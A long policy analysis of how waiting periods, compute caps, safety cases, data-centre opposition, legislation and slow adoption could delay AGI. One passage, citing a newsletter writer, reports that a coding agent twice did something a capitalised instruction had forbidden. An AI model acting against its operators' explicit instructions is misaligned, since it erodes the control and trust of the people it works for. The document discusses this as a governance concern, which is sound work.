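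Both kinds of rule can cover only the developer's internal use of a model, or customers' use as well. If a rule covers only internal use and the developer releases the model immediately, a rival could buy access and use it for AI research while the developer had to wait. Amodei's proposed law would bind all frontier developers, so its drafters would have to decide whether one developer's waiting period also applies to other developers' use of its model.

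Within hours of Amodei's essay, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Such limits would apply to the model itself, however its owner used it.

### How long the modelled delays are

The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate the effect of these measures. SAR marks the full automation of AI research, and TED-AI marks the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

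| Measure | Median delay to SAR | Median delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days, for "dangerous capabilities" in general | No separate figure |

With either wait, SAR arrives roughly one waiting period later and TED-AI nearly two. This agrees with the rule of thumb above, in which every further multiplication of capability adds another wait. The agreement is mildly reassuring because the project's model is much more detailed than the rule.

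The first row is based on the assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland himself calls generous. Amodei's wording covers only significantly more capable models, so many improvements would not be covered. A later start would also shorten the delay. The group expects SAR in 2027, so a law that took effect at the end of that year might come too late to affect it.

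The estimate for the 14-day rule assumes that Anthropic follows it throughout the takeoff, the period in which AI research speeds itself up. Ending the experiment after a few models would achieve much less. The rule also adds nothing if safety tests would have kept a model out of research for two weeks anyway. Lifland still considers the 14 days worthwhile, partly because they let the company practise a method it might need for longer waits.

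All the figures are medians of wide distributions, and they depend on a model that other people would build differently. ronbodkin changed one part of the model, the speed at which AI acquires research taste (the judgement to choose good experiments). He divided research taste into two skills. The first is predicting which small-scale results will hold at full scale. A developer can check these predictions, and so can train the skill. The second is recognising whether a better score reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check.

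In the AI Futures Project's model, taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin kept that rate for the first skill but gave the second only half a standard deviation. With those rates, his model predicts TED-AI in February 2029. When both skills improve at the faster rate, it predicts June 2027, close to the project's own median of July 2027. This assumption about the second skill moves the date by 20 months, at least four times as far as Amodei's waiting period does. The estimated delay could still be right, because it compares two runs of the same model, but a forecaster should worry about the assumption first.

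The pretraining delay is three times as long as the 14-day wait but has a far smaller effect, partly because it happens only once, while the wait applies to every new frontier model. More importantly, smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and UA.News reports that Amodei expects this research to make up for some, but not all, of the lost time. Anthropic's researchers can also use the unreleased models they already have.

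The postponed run will also benefit from what the laboratory learns in the meantime. If algorithms double in efficiency every four to eight months, a run that starts six weeks later gets 13% to 27% more out of the same chips, so the resulting model is better than the one originally planned. Moving more than 100 people off capabilities work may add a little to the delay.

### Caps on research computing

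Waiting periods are one of several ways to slow research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level appear. Many policies fit this definition, and Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what the word means in practice. He warns that unless people work out good mechanisms now, policymakers will adopt a bad one later.

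The AI Futures Project favours a limit on computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a developer's computing power that goes to research on making models more capable. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for this research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for research that does not improve capabilities. The cap would force the company to move computing power from the first use to the other two. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year the intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research at a runaway pace.

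A fall from 64% to 15% leaves capabilities research with less than a quarter of its previous computing power. The amount can still grow, because the cap limits only the share. If the company's total computing power triples each year, as the world's stock roughly did in 2025, its research will be back to the original amount after about 16 months. Research would then have suffered a single setback and continued at something like its old pace, so a delay of about a year is plausible.

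A cap on the share of computing power used for research would have to keep tightening to slow progress lastingly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which time horizons depend on computing power and algorithms, and algorithms improve through experiments that also need computing power. In that model, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the time horizon. A company whose computing power triples each year would therefore have to limit the growth of its research computing to 1.7-fold a year. The cap would have to fall from 15% to about 9% after one year and 5% after two.

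That model rules out by assumption the case that most worries supporters of pacing, in which AI improves its own software without more chips. Evidence also suggests that good ideas don't always need many chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the computing power used to develop each one. The computing power needed for the more demanding innovations has doubled each year, but Barnett doubts that caps on computing would be enough by themselves.

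A cap takes resources away from research on its first day, whereas a waiting period has no effect until the next model is ready. A waiting period becomes more powerful later, when AI does most of the work and a three-month-old model is badly out of date. elifland and romeo rate caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, but say they may well change their minds. They would ideally combine the two, and otherwise push for whichever is clearly more feasible.

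Whether a cap or a wait works better depends on what limits AI research. If experiments are short of chips, a cap slows progress much more than a wait does. If the skill of human or AI researchers is the limit, a wait becomes more important, but a cap still has some effect because AI researchers also run on chips and their work counts towards the cap. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress at Anthropic within a year but had little confidence in that view, which is a reason to combine the two policies.

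Both would slow a developer whether or not its models had become dangerous. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that, if pacing became necessary, the government would first specify the level of automated research that poses severe risks. Only companies that passed that level would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, partly because governments may regulate badly.

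### Rules that require a safety case

Amodei prefers to slow developers by blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Westover (2026) examines a popular version of this idea in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. A developer would have to make a safety case, an argument that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors found the argument unconvincing, the developer would have to stop until it had dealt with their concerns.

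Requiring evidence of safety is attractive because the length of the delay would depend on the danger. Developers would wait only until they had good evidence, so those that already had it would lose little time. A fixed 90-day wait might be pointless for some models and far too short for others.

Westover objects that such a rule could act too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes might not work as well as expected. A rule about deployment also does not cover other dangers, such as thieves stealing a company's research methods and using them to build a harmful model of their own.

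How much a rule slows later models depends partly on the stage at which it applies. Lifland supports a risk assessment before each training run and each internal deployment, and wants the government to be able to block both. These checks would come earlier than checks before release. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger also argues for blocking internal deployment, mostly as part of a system of risk assessments, and prefers this to moving computing power away from research.

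Earlier checks do not solve the other main problem Westover raises, which is that nobody knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgement while under great pressure to let work continue. He expects companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

Writing on thezvi, Mowshowitz expresses similar doubts about risk reports. He supports making them compulsory but can't see how to specify a report that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, separate from its own policy.

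Supporters of safety cases could answer that auditors would become stricter with experience, and that even a poor safety case exposes its gaps to criticism. But nobody can estimate the resulting delay as the AI Futures Project has for waiting periods, because it might range from nothing under lenient auditors to years under auditors who accepted only strong evidence.

### Checking that developers comply

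Outsiders cannot easily verify even a simple rule such as a waiting period, because they can see neither the model nor what the staff do with it. Tech Trenches makes this complaint about Anthropic's 14-day rule. Its writer runs coding agents under written instructions, and one agent twice did something that an instruction in capitals had forbidden. He concludes that a rule is only a request unless some mechanism enforces it. He adds that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt as safety research.

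He has the same complaint about the pretraining delay, since nobody outside Anthropic knew the original start date or will see the run begin. He still believes the company changed its schedule in some way. It had already told investors, in its October filing for a stock-market listing, that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

Evaluators embedded in the companies could check such claims. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised them roughly the same access as employees, but according to thezvi the companies have not provided all of it, partly to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who can't see some projects can't rule out that the company is using a new model on them.

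Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on research, including a delay to internal use, needs verified records of computing power. Without them, a developer could follow the rule on the chips that auditors watch and break it on others.

Larsen and Dean describe a record-keeping system in which the company logs every job on its chips, with details such as the user, time and model. The company then converts its use of different chips to a common unit, sorts the jobs into capabilities research and other uses, and publishes the totals after an independent auditor has checked them. Since the logs name the model, they could also reveal a research job that used one still in its waiting period. The auditor also has to account for idle chips, because a company could report busy ones as spares or as new equipment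 not yet in use.

Classifying jobs as safety or capabilities work is harder than counting them. Training a model to follow instructions, for instance, can make it both safer and more useful. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety. Their definition leaves less room for evasion than Anthropic's exemption, but it makes some safety work compete with everything else under the cap. Anthropic's exemption protects that work, but the work could produce useful capability gains during the 14 days.

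A company could also get around a cap by serving a model to customers and training the next one on the results. Larsen and Dean would therefore have companies separately report the part of customer use that feeds back into training. They admit that the boundary has many awkward cases and that they are not very confident in any given detail. They think an exact definition matters little as long as a company can't make large capability gains with computing power it has declared for other purposes.

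## Public consent, politics and permission to build

Auditors can check a limit on AI research only after a company or government has adopted it, and governments answer partly to voters. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast. That opinion can delay AGI only if it changes someone's decision about building data centres or about training, releasing or paying for models.

| Decision | Who can change it | What a refusal delays |
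|---|---|---|
| Building data centres | Councils, local voters, governors, grid operators | The capability date, if frontier developers end up with less computing power |
| Training a model | National governments, developers | The capability date |
| Releasing a model | National governments, the European Union, developers | The release date, and later capabilities only through lost revenue |
| Funding | Investors, customers, legislators who set taxes | The capability date, gradually |

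### What people say they want

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast". Roughly eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

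CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll in which people wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. Many people seem to want both a slowdown and a lead, so a politician could cite the poll in support of either. YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for the poll on 16–18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points.

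Fox News polled 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 about the pace of AI development (*Voters say go slow on AI development*). When asked to choose between two approaches, eight in ten preferred a careful one that managed the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The wording probably raised support for the first option, since few people like to reject a careful approach.

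Public support for slowing AI dates back to at least August 2023, when YouGov surveyed 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported that 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. The questions in that poll and later ones differ too much to show whether opinion has shifted since. But a clear majority has wanted slower development for three years, while development has sped up. Anyone who added a delay to a forecast because of the 2023 poll would have been wrong to do so.

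Some of the people who build AI agree with the public. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and several current employees of leading AI companies endorsed it (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). They included Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. These employees volunteered their views, so they can't show what a typical colleague thinks, but they do show that alarm about AI isn't confined to people who know little about it.

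Employees could also delay AGI directly by refusing to work on it, because few people have the skills to replace them. That leverage may be shrinking. Rodriguez (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work.

### From opinion to votes

Elections give a better idea of how much people care. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (National Law Review, 2026) counts 41 local measures on data centres in ten states on 3 November, and voters favoured new limits in 40 of them. Other trackers counted up to 47 measures, with much the same result. *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues, puts the total at 265,967 votes, 77% of them for restrictions. That is about the turnout in one congressional district, and the votes came from places where people already cared enough to put the question on the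 ballot.

A national NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Voters can regard several issues as major, so the figure doesn't measure how many would have voted differently if the candidates had agreed about AI.

Many winning candidates had campaigned on data centres. Slade and colleagues, who write for an advocacy outlet, found at least 47 successful congressional candidates who supported a federal moratorium on data centres, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans. They don't say how many such candidates lost, and in a year when Democrats won both chambers, many of the 47 would have won anyway. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" and beat him 50% to 45.1%. However, in FOX 2 Detroit's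 *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, warned against linking the results too directly to data centres.

Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* lists these voters' main worries as the environment, costs and large facilities close to home. Most of them were not trying to stop AGI, and companies can meet many of their complaints without slowing AI. Meta, for example, agreed to pay the utility Entergy Louisiana for seven gigawatts of power, and Entergy claims the deal will save its other customers $20 billion over 20 years. If such offers win people over, the opposition could fade even though people still want slower AI as much as before.

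### Blocked and delayed data centres

Several organisations count the projects that local opposition has stopped, and their totals differ widely. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) includes delays as well as refusals. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the following quarter. Heatmap Pro, a research service, counts only cancellations that followed sustained opposition. Its results appear in Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Relae's count, reported in McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026), is much lower.

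| Count | Period in 2026 | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch, blocked or delayed | January to March | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, blocked or delayed | April to June | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro, cancelled | July to September | Not given | $130 billion |
| Relae, stopped | July to September | 16 | $64 billion |

Heatmap Pro's and Relae's figures for the same three months differ by a factor of two. Heatmap Pro thinks its own figure is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. The upward trend is clearer than the exact totals. Relae counted seven stopped projects in the same quarter of 2025. Heatmap Pro found 25 cancellations in all of 2025, with a combined demand of 4.7 gigawatts, compared with six cancellations in 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as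 Locals Fight Back* (2026).

A company that cancels a plan can often build elsewhere, so a cancellation does not necessarily reduce computing power. The largest technology companies still expected to spend more than $800 billion in 2026. A local vote does not always stop a project either. Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026) reports that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre and construction began weeks later.

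Many of November's measures are also narrow. Some apply only to projects above a threshold such as 25 megawatts, some last as little as 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. A few are much tougher. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that voters in Kansas adopted a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the capacity delayed by local bans at 2.3 gigawatts, compared with 38 gigawatts expected online in 2027.

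State governments can do far more. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on data centers, but the governor vetoed it in April, according to Data Center Frontier's *AI Infrastructure’s Next Bottleneck May Be Public Acceptance*. New York enacted the first statewide moratorium in July. In one week of September, the governors of New Hampshire, Connecticut and Oregon announced pauses or refusals, according to ITPro's *The great data center backlash threatens to disrupt the future*.

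Texas is the largest case. In August its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, paused grid approvals for data centres of 75 megawatts or more, and in September he halted environmental permits. Lacalle (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift*, says this put almost 20% of the American data-centre pipeline at risk of delay. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated Abbott in November, has promised a formal moratorium.

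Sunnucks reports in *Data center diaspora* that Goldman Sachs thinks moratoria could delay as many as 45% of planned American data centres. The article also quotes a consultant who says that 26% of 633 gigawatts of tracked capacity is in states whose new governors plan an immediate halt. But 633 gigawatts is more than 16 times what developers expect to bring online in 2027, so much of that capacity would probably never have opened even without a halt.

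### How lost computing power becomes lost time

Suppose that the computing power available to frontier developers grows by a factor G each year, and that opponents remove a share q of it once. The developers need extra time to get back to where they would have been:

delay = ln(1 / (1 − q)) / ln(G) years.

If computing power grows 2.5 times a year, a one-off loss of 20% delays it by ln(1/0.8) / ln(2.5) = 0.24 years, or about three months. With threefold growth, which is closer to the pace of 2025, the delay is about two and a half months.

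Opponents mostly block planned computing capacity, which is only part of the total. If capacity grows from 1 unit to 2.5 in a year, 60% of the year-end total is new, so blocking a fifth of the new capacity reduces that total by 12%.

| One-off loss | Share of year-end computing power | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 of 38 gigawatts due in a year | 4% | 2 weeks |
| A fifth of a year's new capacity | 12% | 1.7 months |
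| A fifth of all computing power | 20% | 2.9 months |
| 45% of a year's new capacity | 27% | 4.1 months |

The first row corresponds to the local bans, the second roughly to Texas, and the last to Goldman Sachs's upper estimate. All the rows assume that the lost capacity doesn't reappear elsewhere, that growth then returns to its old rate, that frontier developers bear their full share of the loss, and that better algorithms can't make up for missing chips.

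These assumptions mostly exaggerate the delay. Frontier developers can outbid other users for scarce chips, so they would probably bear less than their full share of a loss. If algorithmic efficiency also kept doubling every eight months regardless of chip supply, a 20% loss would cause a delay of only about 1.4 months.

If opposition removed a fifth of new capacity every year, computing power would grow by a factor of 2.2 a year instead of 2.5, and a tenfold increase would take about five months longer. If it removed 45% every year, the delay would be almost 16 months.

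Lacalle puts the construction time of a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States at around 24 months, so a project that a council rejected in late 2026 would probably not have opened before late 2028. Such refusals can hardly affect a forecast of SAR in 2027, but they could matter a good deal to a forecast of AGI in the 2030s. A pause in grid connections takes effect sooner, because it can stop a data centre that is nearly finished.

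Opposition can also make computing power more expensive. The National Law Review expects data centres that already have approval and power to command higher rents as new ones become harder to build. If the price of computing power rose by a quarter, a fixed budget would buy a fifth less, which by the formula again means a delay of about three months. But budgets have grown quickly so far. Chips also cost much more than land or electricity, so even a large rise in a company's power bill adds little to its total costs.

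Congress may raise data centres' costs. The No Harm Data Centers Act would make them pay for all the energy and infrastructure they need, and a bill from Senator Mark Warner would tie their tax benefits to efficiency standards. But the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance on 9 November, might speed up construction. It would change federal permitting and protect households from the cost of data centres' electricity, which would give those households less reason to object to new data centres.

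### What governments can stop now

No federal law requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a frontier model. The accord that President Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed in September is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). He regards the industry as essential to global competition and the stock market. By early December, OpenAI had, by its own decision, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi called the latest frontier model.

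States regulate AI more actively, but they mostly demand information. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't let the state block a training run. In December 2025 Trump ordered a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Congress has been less willing to restrain the states, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

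The European Union has more power over releases. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model that is on the European market. The Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so it can delay a European release without much effect on the capability date. A developer could also sell the model elsewhere first.

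China's 2023 rules on generative AI have a similar limit. Companies must pass a security assessment before they offer certain services to the public, but the rules don't cover research or internal use. Chinese authorities have other ways to stop a company, but at present they treat computing power as a strategic priority, and they don't face elections over data centres.

### The bills in Congress

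Several proposals would give the American government the power it lacks. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes most of them.

| Bill | What it would do | Date it could delay |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use over an imminent catastrophic risk | Capability and release |
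| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban superintelligence, and pause advanced AI until federal rules exist | Capability and release |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist | Capability |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require a means of shutting systems down, which the government could order after certain disasters | Mainly release |
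| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Freeze the construction and expansion of data centres until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law | Capability, through computing power |

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest. It would create a federal department, and companies would need its authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Reckless violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The pause would last until the department had written its rules, so its length would depend on how fast officials worked. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive the bill in January.

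The FRONTIER Act has a better chance of passing because it began with support from both parties. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to let stricter state laws remain in force and to add audits of recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

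Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats will need four Republicans to pass them. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump's term lasts until January 2029, so a federal slowdown before then needs either his consent or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Most of the dates forecasters now give for SAR fall within his term.

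A new law might not be enough either. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary decide whether to suspend a model, and the AI Kill Switch Act would rely on the homeland security secretary. Both officials serve the president, so an administration that opposed a slowdown could decline to use either power, at least until a disaster made it very hard to refuse.

Phil Aroneanu expects political resistance to regulation to give way suddenly. He directs Irreplaceable, a group that has begun a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development. He may be right, since a serious accident could change many votes at once, but a forecaster can't use polls to predict when that will happen. Aroneanu's group modeled itself on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, which drew enormous crowds but never won a binding freeze.

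### Technologies that societies have held back

Other kinds of restraint have lasted for decades. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases in which someone could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall mainly on others. The group has examined nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test vaccines.

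AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that some countries lose billions or tens of billions of dollars a year, and thousands or tens of thousands of lives, by rejecting nuclear power. Some of these countries refused outright, while in others accumulated regulation made new plants too expensive to build. These policies could last because each plant needed approval before construction, opponents knew where to protest, and the countries could burn coal or gas instead.

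Europe's resistance to genetically modified crops shows that a region can restrict a technology for a long time without stopping it. For many years the European Union approved almost no new genetically modified crops for cultivation, while American farmers planted them on most of their maize and soybean land. European farmers managed with conventional seed, but European livestock ate imported modified soya.

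Human reproductive cloning came closer to worldwide restraint. Many countries banned it after the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996, and nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. But cloning was dangerous for the child, few people wanted it, and a country that banned it gave up no wealth or power.

Data centres are large, take years to build and need a permit, and these same features helped opponents of nuclear plants. Models are much harder to restrain, because their developers have no close substitute to turn to and a company can move training abroad more easily than it can move its customers. Partial restraint like Europe's would do little to delay AGI unless it included the leading developers.

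AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than it can prevent the spread of existing designs. Opposition from scientists and activists has kept even research on geoengineering from going ahead. A rival with looser rules doesn't automatically win. The essay points out that Russia and China relaxed some restrictions and approved Covid vaccines before the West, but their vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was still Western.

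Drug regulation may be a closer model for AI than nuclear power is. A reader's comment under *What we’ve learned so far from our Technological Temptations project* notes that both AI and drugs need rules on research as well as on the final product. Medical regulators decide whether human trials may begin. An AI regulator with the same power over training runs could delay the capability date, which rules on sales cannot do directly.

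Sceptics reply that rivalry and money will overcome any such reluctance. Rodriguez notes that even the companies' leaders say they want to slow down, but none wants to go first. In IT Brew's *Data center moratoriums are sweeping the nation*, the industry analyst Holger Mueller says that if some states refuse data centres, companies will build them in other states, Canada or Mexico. The day after the midterms, Alphabet announced a $15 billion data-centre investment in Malaysia. Building abroad has its own dangers. In March Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling*.

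Lacalle makes the same argument about countries. He says that China can build a 100-megawatt data centre in less than a year, and that American moratoria add a bottleneck in the United States to the one that export controls maintain in China. His own figures make the danger look less urgent. The United States received 78% of the world's new AI computing power in the first half of 2026. If it had lost a fifth of that, it would still have added nearly three times as much as all other countries together.

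The commercial argument is harder to answer. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, far more than AI companies earn today. People have resisted it anyway, but no company stood to collect that money. AI developers collect tens of billions of dollars a year and can spend some of it on elections. Campaigners quoted in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent them by about 100 to one on November's ballot measures. The companies lost nearly all of those votes, so money doesn't always overcome reluctance when people can vote directly on a building near their homes, though nobody has yet been able to vote on a training run.

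## The time between release and widespread use

Most businesses may not use a model until years after its developer has trained it, tested it and received permission to sell it. This delay changes the date of AGI only if the forecaster defines AGI by the work AI actually does rather than the work it could do, or if developers need the money or experience that comes from wide use to reach AGI. Otherwise, AGI could arrive on time even if the economy had hardly begun to use AI.

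### All tasks or all occupations

In surveys of AI researchers, changing the definition can move the forecast date a long way. AI Impacts has run the same survey four times since 2016. Researchers answered the newest edition in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the group invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

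One version of the question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence. Another is when it will be possible to build machines that do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the year by which the researchers' combined forecast gave each a 50% chance of happening. The rows for 2022 and 2023, from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, are included for historical context.

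| Edition | All tasks | All occupations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 2060 | 2164 | About 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2016 edition, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had put the date for all tasks 45 years away, in 2061.

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Differences between the groups of respondents cannot explain the gap, because AI Impacts assigns people to versions of a question at random, according to its *FAQ*. The survey team does not know why the gap is so large. Perhaps a question about jobs reminds people of what keeps humans in them, such as trust, law and habit. But both questions ask what machines could do, not what employers would buy, so the 56-year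 gap is not an estimate of how long adoption takes.

A writer can therefore cite an earlier or later date by choosing between the two questions. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued against a prediction of AGI by 2027 and cited the survey's date for full automation of labour, which is in the 2100s, although the same survey gave 2047 for all tasks. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the answers to both questions from an earlier edition. In the pooled results, the median researcher gives automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and a quarter of researchers give it 1% or less by 2048.

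Even the newest answers predate GPT-5 and the current coding agents. Researchers at frontier developers are probably underrepresented, since their employers now publish less. "Every task" is a harder standard to meet than most cognitive work, so the same people would probably give a date for AGI even earlier than 2042.

### From a model to a habit

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy at the pace of earlier technologies. They separate invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, gives an example of each. A new language model is an invention, a better legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption, such as individuals making simple apps with AI, and adaptation, when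 people change what they do because the technology exists.

These steps take very different amounts of time. Developers now release models every few weeks. Turning a model into a dependable product may take months, because testing the model doesn't show whether the product is useful. An organisation may then need years to change its procedures. American factories had electric motors by the 1890s but gained little productivity from them until the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings around the motors.

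AI spreads most slowly in uses where a mistake can injure someone. A hospital needs evidence from its own patients before it relies on a prediction, because good results elsewhere can be misleading. One widely used American tool for predicting sepsis missed about two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it. Kannegieter similarly argues that 90% accuracy would be useless in driving. In 2023, news leaked that Cruise's self-driving cars still needed human help every 2.5 to 5 miles.

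According to Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor count most advances in generative AI so far as invention, with a little innovation, and regard diffusion as a distant goal. This is a forecast of when AI will be widely adopted, so someone who expects a developer to have AGI in 2028 could accept all of it.

In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and thinks it has an even chance of arriving by 2034. He calls the time between AGI's arrival and AI actually doing half of those jobs the diffusion gap. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to reach most jobs after becoming invaluable for them, and he thinks AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way.

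### Erdil's extrapolation from revenue

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated. He extrapolated revenue because no benchmark measures how much remote work AI can take over.

Erdil begins with the wages at stake. Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or $7.4 trillion a year. The United States is about a quarter of the world economy, which suggests some $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. He then calculates that Nvidia's revenue, his proxy for the AI industry's, would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at a constant percentage rate.

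Erdil thinks AI revenue growth will slow, as growth did for internet companies. Their combined revenue roughly doubled every year in the 1990s, and then the growth rate fell tenfold. He expects the growth rate of AI revenue to fall by about 30% with each doubling, so each doubling takes 43% longer than the one before.

Nvidia has since reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2026, 106% more than a year earlier. Its annualised revenue rose from $187 billion to $385 billion. The table shows when annual revenue would reach $20 trillion from each starting point. In the first two rows, the next doubling takes a year.

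| Growth from then on | Starting from mid-2025 | Starting from mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 2032 | 2032 |
| Each doubling takes 43% longer | 2049 | 2042 |
| Rises by $80 billion a year | 2270s | 2270s |

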